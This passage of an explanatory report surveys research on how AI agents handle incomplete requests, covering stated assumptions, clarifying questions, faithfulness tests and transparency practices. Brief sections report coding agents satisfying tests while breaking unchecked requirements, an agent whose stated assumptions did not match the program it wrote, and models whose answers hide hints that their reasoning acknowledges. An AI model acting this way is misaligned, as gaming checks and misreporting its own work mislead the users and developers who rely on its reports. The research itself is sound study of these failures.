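If three flights break only the time limit and one breaks only the price limit, the time limit has a 75% chance of being the mistake. The full method also allows for several mistakes at once. The agent keeps interpretations that are probably right, drops those that are very probably wrong, and asks the user about any in between.

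In conversations on four subjects, Loci needed 46% to 79% fewer extra exchanges than the best alternative to reach the right answer. The tests assumed that users' confirmations were reliable. The method also needs a list of everything the user might want, which is much easier to produce for flights than for software.

Wu's system uses a language model to list the assumptions in a program. It links each assumption to the lines that depend on it and rewrites only those lines if the developer changes the assumption. In a test with GPT-4o, these edits were less than half as large as when the model rewrote the whole program. However, only 83% of the edited programs compiled, compared with all of the rewritten ones. Most of the failures occurred because a change broke code that depended on another assumption.

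Simply asking GPT-4o to edit the existing program produced slightly larger changes, and all of those programs compiled. The links are therefore useful mainly for showing a developer which decision led to which change. But they were unreliable, since the standard version of the system located the right lines for only 57% of the assumptions in examples that people had checked. An agent can use its dependency marks to decide where to start, but it should test the whole program afterwards.

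### Asking before and during the work

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, measured how much a coding agent gains from asking about missing details. They started with 500 bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects, all of which human reviewers had judged complete enough to work from. GPT-4o then shortened each report to a vague summary, leaving out details such as code and error messages. The agents worked in three settings:

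- with the full report;
- with only the summary and no chance to ask;
- with the summary and a simulated user who had the full report.

In the last setting, the prompt told the agent that details were missing and that it had to ask for them. Asking raised the share of problems solved by up to 74% compared with the summary alone. Claude Sonnet 4 performed 89% as well as it did when given the full report, compared with 59% for DeepSeek-V2 and 54% for Llama 3.1 70B.

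In a separate experiment, agents received either a full report or a summary and decided whether to ask questions. The table shows how often they asked under a neutral prompt, which allowed questions if anything was unclear, and under a prompt that strongly encouraged questions.

| Model | Summary, neutral prompt | Full report, neutral prompt | Summary, strong prompt | Full report, strong prompt |
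|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 8% | 82% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% | 0% | 90% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% | 0% | 34% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% | 30% | 6% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 46% | 94% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4 was the only model that, with both prompts, asked questions about most of the summaries but few of the full reports. Whether Llama asked questions hardly depended on whether details were missing. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, although it solves fully described problems about as well as Claude Sonnet 4. Skill at coding therefore does not ensure that a model asks when it should.

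When the agents had to ask, the two Claude Sonnet models read the code first and asked only about what they could not find there. Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen 3 Coder got a similar amount of information, but Claude Sonnet 4 averaged four questions and Qwen 3 Coder averaged six. The summaries were probably vaguer than most real requests, since people who write incomplete reports still tend to include some code or an error message. The simulated user was also unusually cooperative.

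More recent agents still depend heavily on asking questions. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) built 100 tasks from real freelance software jobs, each worth at least $4,000. The agent could question a simulated client before it began coding but not afterwards. GPT-6 Astra did best of nine models, and 67% of its programs passed every test. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 6% of the tasks without asking anything, 49% after asking questions and 75% when it received the complete requirements at the start.

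Li and colleagues also let two models ask questions throughout the work, which made the results worse. GPT-5.6 Luna's pass rate fell from 49% to 26%, and GLM-5.3 Flash's from 39% to 13%. The agents may have treated assumptions they had already replaced as current requirements, though the lower scores don't prove this. Both models were among the weakest in the comparison, but the result is still a reason to settle as much as possible in the plan.

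But a plan will not settle everything. When the models stopped asking questions, they had complete information on, on average, only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements. In the real conversations the tasks were based on, about 31% of the requirements missing from the first request came up after the first quarter of the conversation. An agent therefore has to keep its list of assumptions up to date and clearly mark the ones it has replaced.

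### Requirements that nobody wrote down

Omissions cause a different problem when a developer writes one set of instructions and a model follows it for thousands of users. For example, a travel company might forget to tell its chatbot to mention visas. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) drew up 60 plausible requirements for three such applications and tested what happened when the instructions left some out.

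In 41% of cases, the model met an omitted requirement at least 98% of the time. It did so most often for formatting (71%) and least often for requirements that apply only in certain situations, such as warning about the weather (23%). Developers are also most likely to miss these situational requirements when trying out a few examples.

An unstated assumption that works today may also fail when the model is updated. Large drops in performance after a change of model were almost twice as common for omitted requirements as for stated ones. One version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than its predecessor to produce text that readers could skim. An agent that repeats a task every month should therefore record which model it used and recheck its unstated assumptions when the model changes.

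Stating every requirement can lower accuracy, which fell by up to 19% as the instructions grew longer. Yang and colleagues did better by searching for the requirements that the model would not meet by itself and stating mainly those, which also shortened the instructions by 43%.

Agents sometimes ignore requirements that they have recognised. *TestJack* (2026) suggests that training contributes to this, because a model earns no reward for behaviour that the tests do not check. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) describes agents that consider a correct solution, then make an assumption that the task does not support, and so choose a solution that breaks a requirement. In one case, new data could overwrite information that the program was supposed to keep.

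The assumptions an agent reports can differ from what it built. In one freelance task, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly explained that the program should reject malformed data, but the program it wrote turned some of that data into a valid empty list. An agent should check each remaining assumption against the finished work before reporting it.

### Plans in current products

Several products now show the user a plan. Since March 2026, ChatGPT has been able to show one at the start of a response from GPT-5.4 Thinking, and the user can redirect the model while it works. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* describes this as a way to reach a suitable result with fewer messages. GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI coding model released a month earlier, also lets the user redirect it during a task.

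*Programming by Chat* (2026), an analysis of 11,579 real programming sessions, mentions the coding tools GitHub Spec Kit and Amazon Kiro, which store the design and task list in documents that guide the agent. A developer can return to such a document after several days, but can redirect a response in progress only while watching it. A third of developers' messages in the sessions were 50 characters or shorter, which leaves the agent a great deal to fill in.

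A plan can still leave out the assumption that matters. Step 4, "Add up each team's spending by month", is accurate, but the finance department could approve it without realising that the agent counts tickets by date of purchase.

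## Testing whether stated assumptions help

An agent can tell the finance department that it counts tickets in the month of purchase. This helps only if someone there reads the statement, notices that the assumption is wrong and gets a better report after correcting it. Researchers have measured individual steps, but rarely with users, and never the whole sequence.

### Research agents given incomplete questions

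In October 2026, Wen and colleagues compared research agents that stated an assumption with agents that showed no sign of noticing a gap. To collect real questions, they had three junior researchers, in electrical engineering, computer science and construction science, spend two weeks asking an agent called DR Tulu about their own work. The agent could not continue a conversation, so when a report missed the point, the researchers rewrote the question and resubmitted it until they were satisfied.

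This gave 203 pairs of first and final questions. In 176 pairs, the final question contained information that the first one lacked. Of those 176 first questions, 45% lacked scope, 37% lacked precise terminology and 33% lacked preferences about the answer. About a fifth lacked more than one of these.

Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of detail from complete questions in three existing test sets. One question asked about inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, for patients who have had their tonsils out. When the question no longer mentioned tonsils, DR Tulu wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. The shortened questions were fairly realistic. When GPT-4o had to tell them from the researchers' own first attempts, it was right only 58% of the time in one run and 54% in another.

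Three agents answered the questions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the reports against what the complete question had asked for. Another model sorted the runs into three groups:

- Ask: the agent asked the user a question instead of answering.
- Assume: the agent recognised the gap and answered on a stated assumption.
- Unaware: the agent answered without any sign of having noticed the gap.

These labels agreed almost perfectly with the researchers' own on a sample of about 192 responses. The table gives percentages for questions with every applicable detail removed.

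| Test set | Agent | Ask | Assume | Unaware | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA | DR Tulu | 0.2 | 12.6 | 87.2 | 62.8 |
| ResearchQA | GPT-5.4 with search tools | 18.1 | 7.6 | 74.3 | 64.8 |
| ResearchQA | Tongyi DeepResearch | 1.2 | 6.0 | 92.8 | 60.2 |
| ScholarQA-Bench | DR Tulu | 1.0 | 12.9 | 86.1 | 35.5 |
| ScholarQA-Bench | GPT-5.4 with search tools | 12.9 | 13.9 | 73.1 | 25.8 |
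| ScholarQA-Bench | Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.5 | 15.5 | 84.0 | 52.8 |
| DeepResearch Bench | DR Tulu | 1.0 | 51.0 | 48.0 | 43.6 |
| DeepResearch Bench | GPT-5.4 with search tools | 12.6 | 32.6 | 54.7 | 45.4 |
| DeepResearch Bench | Tongyi DeepResearch | 2.0 | 18.0 | 80.0 | 40.0 |

Scores fell by 26% to 65%, although the smallest drop comes to 28% when calculated from the printed averages. Removing only the preferences lowered scores less than removing the scope or the technical terms.

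Removing details from the questions did not significantly reduce the share of cited documents that supported the claims, for the two agents whose reports include citations. With every applicable detail removed, the share was about 51% for DR Tulu and 69% for GPT-5.4, close to the figures for the complete questions. Checking the references would therefore probably not help a user tell that a report had answered the wrong question.

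The agents seem to have filled the gaps with what they had learned in training. Their searches contained fewer words from the user's question and, in most cases, more words that had not appeared in anything they had read during the task. Wen and colleagues suggest that an agent could treat a rise in such words as a warning that the question is incomplete.

### Why the runs with stated assumptions scored worse

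Runs labelled Assume lost more quality than runs labelled Unaware in three of the four conditions (scope, terminology, preferences or everything removed). This may not mean that stating assumptions lowers quality, because the agents chose when to state one and may have done so mainly on the harder questions. Wen and colleagues offer a similar explanation.

Suppose there are 100 easy and 100 hard questions, and that stating an assumption slightly reduces the loss on both. The figures are invented.

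| Questions | Runs with a stated assumption | Average loss with it | Runs without one | Average loss without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20 | 8 points | 80 | 10 points |
| Hard | 80 | 35 points | 20 | 40 points |
| All | 100 | 29.6 points | 100 | 16 points |

Stating the assumption lowers the loss in both rows, but the overall loss is almost twice as large with a stated assumption because most of the runs that state one are on hard questions.

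Two examples suggest that something like this happened. When "moderate-to-severe" was removed from a question about a drug for moderate-to-severe eczema, DR Tulu still covered severe cases and kept its perfect score, so it had little need to state an assumption. But when "a fungus" replaced the name of a species that traps worms in nets, DR Tulu stated that it would interpret the nets in two different kinds of fungus, and its score fell from 0.75 to 0.25.

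The comparison also pools the three test sets. DR Tulu stated an assumption in 51% of runs on DeepResearch Bench but about 13% on the other two, and the sets differ in how much quality the agents lost. Part of the difference between Assume and Unaware may therefore come from differences between the test sets.

More importantly, no user could reply to the model. A user who read DR Tulu's sentence about two kinds of fungus could have named the species and received a better report. The study scored the report before any such correction, so it does not measure the main expected benefit of stating an assumption. It also scored clarifying questions before anyone could answer them, and a reply that only asks for clarification presumably scores almost nothing against a list of required content. If all of GPT-5.4's questions on ResearchQA scored zero, they could account for about 0.11 of its fall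 from 0.61 to 0.22.

The three researchers who supplied the original questions corrected the agent by rewriting them. But they had been told to check every report carefully, and they shared only the questions that needed rewriting. Their 203 pairs of original and rewritten questions therefore show what people add when they correct an agent, but not how often people notice that a correction is needed.

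### Whether people notice and correct wrong assumptions

Few studies have measured whether stated assumptions help. The closest is *Error Awareness and Recovery in Conversational Spoken Language Interfaces* (Bohus, 2007), which analysed 449 calls to a telephone system that reserved meeting rooms and often misheard its callers. Sometimes the system repeated what it had understood and moved on, as in "starting at 2 p.m. ... until what time?", which resembles stating an assumption. At other times it asked the caller to confirm, as in "Did you say 10 a.m.?"

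Callers failed to correct a mistake in 29 of 279 cases (10%) when it appeared in a direct question, and in 118 of 229 cases (52%) when the system repeated it and moved on. The system tended to ask directly when it was less confident, so the two sets of mistakes may not be fully comparable, but the difference is large.

Callers were selective about which mistakes they corrected. Of the 118 mistakes they did not correct at once, they corrected 49 later in the call, and 47 of those affected whether they would get the right room. They never corrected another 14 that mattered. Bohus does not report how many of the 111 mistakes that callers corrected at once mattered. If none did, callers corrected 77% of the mistakes that mattered (47 of 61), and if all did, they corrected 92% (158 of 172).

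That range includes 88%, the correction rate above which stating an assumption about the rail pass beats asking, at the invented prices used earlier. But callers had just said what time they wanted, so they could easily recognise a wrong one, whereas a passenger may never have counted their train journeys and so may not notice a wrong assumption about them.

*Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) studied 18 experienced Python users who analysed data with a tool that used GPT-4 Turbo. All three versions of the tool displayed the model's assumptions. In one version, users could only read the assumptions and object by chat. In another, they could edit all the assumptions at the start, and in the third, they could edit them step by step.

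The researchers chose tasks that the model always got wrong without help, such as finding the top products by Nivea when the data listed several sub-brands. Participants knew that their job was to find mistakes, but in 31 of 108 attempts they declared the task finished while a mistake remained. They needed 13 hints when the assumptions were fixed, 10 when they could edit the assumptions at the start, and 8 when they could edit them step by step. This difference could easily be due to chance.

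Participants felt more in control when they could edit the assumptions. One said that with fixed assumptions they would "just go with it as opposed to being critical". Every version displayed assumptions, so the experiment cannot show whether displaying them was better than hiding them.

*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger and more recent experiment on clarifying questions. In it, 180 people faced everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock. Each person received three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement shown on the same screen. For example, a recommendation might propose installation in two weeks when the deadline was one week. Half of the participants answered two questions about their preferences first.

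| Measure | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing a recommendation | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Faulty recommendations in which participants named the mistake | 38% | 30% |

The difference in the last row could be due to chance, but the other two are statistically significant. Most participants missed most of the mistakes, although about four in five said they usually compared options and checked details when using AI. The requirements came from invented scenarios, and people may check more carefully when the money is their own. The faulty sentences also gave no hint that they might be wrong. Wording such as "I'm assuming you can wait two weeks for installation" might have caught more people's attention, but Zheng and colleagues did not test it.

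Participants who answered questions named 23% of the mistakes on subjects the assistant had asked about, compared with 37% of mistakes on other subjects. If a model asks whether the passenger prefers convenience or low cost, and then states that it is assuming 90 journeys a year, the passenger may trust it to have understood their travel habits too, and overlook a mistake in that number. The earlier comparison counted only the time it takes to answer a question, so it may underestimate the downside of asking.

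None of these experiments gave people the same answer from a current chatbot with and without a stated assumption, so we still don't know how often people make corrections when they ask for everyday advice.

### A randomised experiment

Researchers could measure it by deciding at random which users see the assumption. For the rail pass, the experiment might run as follows:

1. Recruit people who are deciding whether to buy a yearly pass.
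2. A week before, send them a long questionnaire about travel that includes how many journeys they expect to make.
3. Have everyone ask the model the same incomplete question.
4. Randomly give each person one of four replies.
5. Let them continue the conversation for as long as they like, then record which ticket they choose and how long they took.

The four replies would be:

- the recommendation to buy the pass, with no stated assumption;
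- the same recommendation with the assumption and its change condition;
- the same recommendation with an equally long sentence about something else, such as how to collect the pass;
- a clarifying question about the number of journeys, followed by an answer.

The sentence about collecting the pass shows whether extra text alone changes how carefully people read. The questionnaire identifies the people for whom the assumption is wrong without drawing their attention to it. But answering the questionnaire might lead people to think about their travel or form a preference, so a random half should receive it after the experiment instead of before.

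The main result should be the average amount of money that people lose by choosing the wrong ticket. The average should include people for whom the assumption was right, because a confusing sentence could still persuade a commuter to give up a pass that would have saved them money. Satisfaction is a poor substitute, because participants in the smart-lock experiment were more satisfied when they had answered questions, even though they accepted more mistakes.

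The experiment would need many people. To estimate a correction rate of about 85% to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, the number of people for whom the assumption is wrong must be at least:

*n = 1.96² × 0.85 × 0.15 / 0.05² ≈ 196*

If the assumption is wrong for 30% of people, about 650 must see it. Researchers could reduce that number by recruiting more occasional travellers, then weighting the results to match ordinary users.

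A cheaper version could reuse the questions that Wen and colleagues shortened. The same agent would answer each question twice, once with an instruction to state its most important assumption and once without, so both runs would be equally difficult. A person who had read the complete question would send one reply to each report, without knowing whether the agent had received the instruction. The researchers would score each report before and after the reply. If stated assumptions help people correct an agent, the reports that include them should improve more.

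### Measuring each step

Stating assumptions can fail because the model doesn't notice that the request is unclear, the model states the wrong assumption, the user doesn't correct it, or the model handles the correction badly. An overall result doesn't show a developer which of these to fix, so the table gives a measure for each step, with invented sample scores.

| Step | Measure | Sample score |
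|---|---|---|
| Detection | Share of incomplete requests in which the model identifies a gap | 80% |
| Choice of assumption | Share of those in which it states the load-bearing assumption | 75% |
| Correction rate | Share of users for whom that assumption is wrong who correct it | 60% |
| Quality after correction | Share of corrected users who end up with the right answer | 90% |
| Time cost | Extra time to read an assumption, and to correct one | 5 seconds, 20 seconds |

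Suppose 1,000 people ask about the rail pass and the model's guess is wrong for 300 of them. The model detects that information is missing in 240 of those 300 cases, and in 180 of the 240 it states the assumption its advice depends on. Of those 180 users, 108 correct the assumption, and 97 of them then get the right advice. Each step succeeds at least 60% of the time, but about two-thirds of the 300 users still end up with the wrong ticket.

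Reading and correcting assumptions still takes little time. Eight hundred people spend 5 seconds each reading an assumption, and 108 spend 20 seconds each correcting it. That is about 103 minutes in all, or roughly a minute for each $360 mistake avoided.

A test of detection should also measure how often the model wrongly reports a gap in a complete request. Otherwise, a model that always reports a gap would score 100%, and Su and Cardie found that many models also flag clear questions. The test should therefore include both versions of each request, such as the rail question with and without the number of journeys.

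The tester checks whether the answer depends on the assumption by changing the assumption and rerunning the request. The model should do the same when it chooses which assumptions to state.

Testers will miss some corrections if they count only explicit objections. In the telephone study, callers tried to correct 48% of wrongly repeated details straight away, but only 33% of replies to such details contained a word such as "no". Some callers just said the right value again. If the model states a change condition, the passenger may buy single tickets without replying. The tester should therefore look at what people finally do as well as what they write.

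It also helps to ask people afterwards what they noticed. In the smart-lock experiment, participants named the mistake in only 72% of the cases where they later said they had noticed it. If people don't notice a wrong assumption, the model should probably state it in a different place or more specifically. If they notice but say nothing, correcting it may take too much effort.

The best way to judge an answer given after a correction is to compare it with the answer from a new conversation in which the user supplies the detail from the start. Models often do worse when the detail arrives after a wrong answer, and this comparison measures how much worse. The tester should also include users who change an assumption that was right, or who give a wrong number when correcting one.

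### Testing whether the change condition is faithful

A model's statement about its answer is faithful if it names what actually determined the answer. A model might write "I'd recommend single tickets if you make fewer than 50 journeys" and then recommend the pass to someone who makes 30. That statement is unfaithful because it misdescribes how the model chooses its recommendation, even though single tickets are the better choice below 50 journeys.

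A change condition is easy to test because it predicts what the model will do. *AbstentionBench* and similar tests need labelled questions, but here the model's own statement supplies the expected result. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) uses the same idea. A model changes a text so that its own prediction about the text should change, and the explanation counts as faithful if the prediction does change. For the rail pass, the test has four steps:

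1. Record the recommendation and its change condition.
2. Start a new conversation with the same request, plus a sentence that makes the assumption false.
3. Repeat this 30 times and count how often the recommendation changes.
4. Do the same with values just above and below the threshold, and with a fact that the model did not say would matter.

Using a new conversation is important because models' answers can depend heavily on whether they can still see their original answer and the request to explain it, as *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) found. In one example, a model tried to rewrite a maths problem so that the answer would be 25. When given the rewritten problem in a new conversation, it answered 26, but the correct answer was 22.

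Each request needs to be tested repeatedly because a model can answer it differently each time. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) sampled 30 responses before each change to a request and 30 after. When Gemma 3 27B explained a short program, it misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses. After the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it did so in only one. A claim that a change would affect the model's behaviour counted as true if the frequency of that behaviour shifted by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it shifted by 15 points or less.

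The table applies those limits to invented results for the rail pass. The model has said it would switch to single tickets below 50 journeys.

| Added to the request | Expected advice | Replies recommending the pass | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The pass | 28 of 30 | None | Baseline |
| "I'll make 55 journeys." | The pass | 27 of 30 | 3 points | As expected |
| "I'll make 45 journeys." | Single tickets | 18 of 30 | 33 points | Unclear |
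| "I'll make 20 journeys." | Single tickets | 1 of 30 | 90 points | As expected |
| "I own a car." | The pass | 27 of 30 | 3 points | As expected |

This model describes its behaviour correctly for someone who rarely travels, but its stated threshold is unreliable, because at 45 journeys it still recommends the pass more often than not. The row about the car checks for influences that the model left out. If owning a car had reversed the advice, the change condition would have been incomplete even if every other row were right.

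The tester should then repeat step 2 inside the original conversation, since that is where a user would write "Actually, I'll only make 20 journeys." If the advice changes in a new conversation but not in the original one, the condition is faithful but the model handles corrections badly.

A model's statement can be faithful and its advice still wrong. A model could state that it switches at 80 journeys and do so, which would cost a passenger with 70 journeys $240. The tester also needs to check the threshold against the prices.

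Models have done poorly on the part of this test that concerns thresholds. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had seven models make predictions, such as whether a person of a given age and education earned over $50,000. The models then said what changes would reverse their predictions. On the income task, these changes worked 97% of the time on average. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the figure fell to 36%, because the models usually changed too little.

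Without that instruction, the models often made changes so large that they showed nothing about where the boundary was. When asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 chose the largest available value for every feature in 46% of cases. Telling the passenger to buy single tickets if they never take the train would be similarly uninformative. The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, and they had to estimate the boundary without calculating it. For the rail pass, a model can calculate the threshold from the prices, which should be more reliable.

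Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to predict whether a given change to a request would alter their behaviour, and both improved, even on kinds of request not included in the training. But a different model trained on the same data predicted the first model's behaviour just as well. They found no evidence that a model has special access to the reasons for its own answers. A developer should therefore rerun the request with the fact changed before trusting a model's account of what would change its advice.

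### Whether models follow the guidance on assumptions

The tests described so far measure whether stated assumptions would help. A simpler question is whether models state them when their developers want them to. Two sets of tests measure how well models follow their developers' published guidelines, but the overall scores combine the guidance on stating assumptions with many other rules.

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 16 models follow their developers' guidelines. A language model wrote requests to test each guideline, and models judged the replies. In the main measure, each developer's own model both wrote the replies and judged them. Anthropic's models followed Anthropic's guidelines in 81.6% of cases, OpenAI's followed the Model Spec in 75.9%, and Google's followed an older set of rules for its Sparrow chatbot in 64%. The documents differ, so these scores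 do not rank the companies' models on a common scale. The study used the April 2025 Model Spec, which came before the October guidance described earlier.

OpenAI's tests, which Guo and Wolfe published in March 2026, are more recent. The overall compliance rates were:

| Model | Compliance with the Model Spec |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
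| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

These rates come from 596 requests that cover 225 parts of the Model Spec, fewer than three for each part on average. A part with three requests can only score 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so we could learn little even from a separate score for stating assumptions. The requests are also mostly simple and do not include tasks carried out by agents, in which a wrong assumption can do the most damage. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they are not weighted by importance or by how often such requests occur.

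The judges can also apply a rule too literally. In one case reported by Ahmed and colleagues, a guideline required models to help prevent imminent harm but give only generic advice. The judges marked replies as violations for explaining how to perform CPR, which could have saved someone's life. A judge that looks only for the words "I'm assuming" could make the opposite mistake and approve a vague statement such as "I'm assuming typical usage".

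Guo and Wolfe reduced such errors by writing sample replies, having people label them as compliant or not, and checking that the grading instructions led to the same verdicts. A test of this one guideline could do the same with 200 requests, half complete and half missing a detail that would change the answer. A reply to an incomplete request would pass if it named the missing detail and said how the answer depends on it, or asked about it when a mistake would have serious consequences. A reply to a complete request would pass only if it answered without stating as an assumption something the user had already confirmed.

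## Comparison with other ways of making recommendations transparent

A model that states its assumptions well can still quote an old price, argue badly or favour a product because somebody has paid for it. Developers use other practices to expose such problems. A chatbot can give reasons for its advice, show its reasoning, state its confidence, cite sources or describe what would have led to different advice. Companies also label paid content and publish system cards, which describe a model and report its test results.

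Suppose a model recommends the $600 pass to a passenger who makes 24 journeys a year and would pay only $288 for single tickets. The table gives invented examples of what this passenger might read under each practice.

| Practice | What the passenger might read | Who can check it | Problem it can expose | Reveals the wrong guess about travel? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons | "The pass covers every journey and saves you queueing." | Anyone who knows the subject | A weak argument | No |
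| "Because you liked" note | "Recommended because you looked at rush-hour trains." | The user | Old or misread history | Possibly |
| Visible reasoning | "They probably commute, so about 400 journeys." | Researchers who can rerun the model | A faulty step | If the passenger reads it |
| Confidence statement | "I'm 90% sure the pass is better." | Developers, over many answers | A shaky answer | No |
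| Source citation | "The pass costs $600," with a link | Anyone who opens the link | A wrong price | No |
| Counterfactual explanation | "If you made 40 journeys a year, I'd have recommended single tickets." | The user and researchers | A wrong fact about the user | Yes |
| System card | "The model gave good travel advice in 92% of tests." | Outside evaluators | An unreliable model | No |
| Paid-placement label | "Sponsored by the railway" | The company and its auditors | A conflict of interest | No |
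| Stated assumption | "I'm assuming you take the train to work most days." | The user | A wrong guess about the user | Yes |

Only the counterfactual explanation and the stated assumption would reliably show the passenger that the advice doesn't fit. The note about rush-hour trains might too, if the passenger remembers looking them up for a friend.

### Reasons and source citations

Chatbots usually give reasons after an answer. A reader can judge whether avoiding queues is a good reason to buy a pass, but not whether it influenced the model's choice.

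In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues tested how explanations and links affect people's decisions. They gave 308 people eight factual questions each, along with replies from a fictional chatbot that was wrong half the time. Each reply came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. Participants then gave their own answer and could write a follow-up question they would have liked to ask.

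| Reply | Agreed with correct answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Had a follow-up question after a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% | 65% |
| With an explanation | 78% | 83% | 28% |
| With links | 73% | 68% | 47% |
| With both | 80% | 77% | 26% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Agreement with wrong answers was high even without an explanation because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. The last column, which shows the share of people who wanted to send a follow-up message, matters most for incomplete requests because users correct a model's wrong guess by sending one. An explanation more than halved that share.

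People accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted them. For example, one reply claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent.

Links alone reduced agreement with wrong answers by ten points, even though people opened them in only about 28% of cases. Adding an explanation removed most of that benefit. The links in this experiment were unusually good because they led to real, mostly accurate pages, so anyone who opened one had a fair chance of finding the mistake.

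People may trust an answer more because it has citations, even if they don't check them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions and rated how much they trusted the answers. Citations raised trust even when the researchers had picked them at random from other people's questions, although relevant ones raised it more. Participants checked the citations in fewer than 10% of the answers that had any.

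In practice, chatbots often give users no source to open. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 exchanges from two public collections. Among replies that made a checkable claim or recommendation, 32% appealed to research, reports, experts or other authorities, but only 1.3% contained a web address. Users asked for support or disputed the reply 29% of the time. The collections end in 2025 and may lack some links that users saw, so current chatbots probably include links more often. The records also don't show whether users checked claims elsewhere.

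A link to the railway's fares page would let the passenger spot an outdated price, but the number of journeys this passenger makes isn't anywhere on that website.

Recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products, often give a short reason such as "because you liked" a certain film. Users can tell whether they liked the film or a child was using the account, but not whether the film led to the suggestion.

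Much of the research on such notes asks people how they feel about them. For example, in *From latent factors to language* (2025), Manderlier, Lecron and colleagues had 326 people rate explanations written by a language model on qualities such as transparency, persuasion and trust. *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs* (2025) describes a study of 341 people in which users of a fitness planner trusted its recommendations less when they learned that it relied on their friends' activities, and preferred recommendations based on their own behaviour. These findings show that the stated reason affects trust, but they do not show that it helps people choose better films or fitness plans.

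### Visible reasoning

Some reasoning models let users read their intermediate steps. These steps may include the assumption the passenger needs to know about, such as "they probably commute", even if the answer leaves it out.

Researchers study such omissions by planting hints. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), the hint is a sentence claiming that a Stanford professor favours an option the model had not chosen. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers can check whether it acknowledges the hint. In a similar test, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found references to the hint in 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their answers. *Lie to Me* (2026) found a wider gap in the open model GPT-OSS-120B, which acknowledged hints in 93% of its reasoning and none of its answers.

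The model's guess that the passenger commutes could be missing from the answer in the same way, though these tests did not look at guesses about users. Reading the model's reasoning would then help, but *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seems to be a summary of it. The summary may leave out the guess too.

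A model's reasoning affects its answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) used requests for which three models included a particular item in over 99% of their answers. When the researchers inserted hints into the reasoning, the two Qwen models included the item in less than 15% of their answers.

It is harder to tell whether the written steps give a complete account. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. A model may also mention a hint that had no influence, for instance when it compares its finished answer with the professor's. The results also depend on the scoring method. In *Lie to Me*, one method rated 70% of the reasoning as faithful and another 83%.

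Palod and colleagues tested whether seeing the reasoning helps people recognise wrong answers. They showed 125 high-school graduates difficult problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, each with an answer from the model DeepSeek-R1. Half of the answers were wrong. The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five versions.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
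|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| The full reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, showing people the full reasoning raised their acceptance of correct answers and left their acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that seeing the reasoning makes people accept answers regardless of whether they are right. People shown arguments for and against an answer were the least likely to accept wrong ones, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the 7-point difference from the group shown no explanation could easily be chance.

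### Confidence statements

A confidence statement gives the model's estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. A user with a single answer can't test a figure such as "90% sure", because one wrong answer doesn't disprove it. A developer can test it by collecting many answers with that label and counting how many are right.

A single figure also doesn't show what the model is unsure about. A passenger who reads "I'm 70% sure the pass is better" can't tell that the doubt is about their own travel, which they could clear up themselves.

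Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested several ways of showing a model's uncertainty. They had 192 people without medical jobs answer eight hard medical questions with help from a model whose answers were wrong half the time. One group saw no indication of uncertainty. Each of the other groups saw either a score for the whole answer, scores for each step of the argument, or shading on the most uncertain words. Everyone could open links or search the web.

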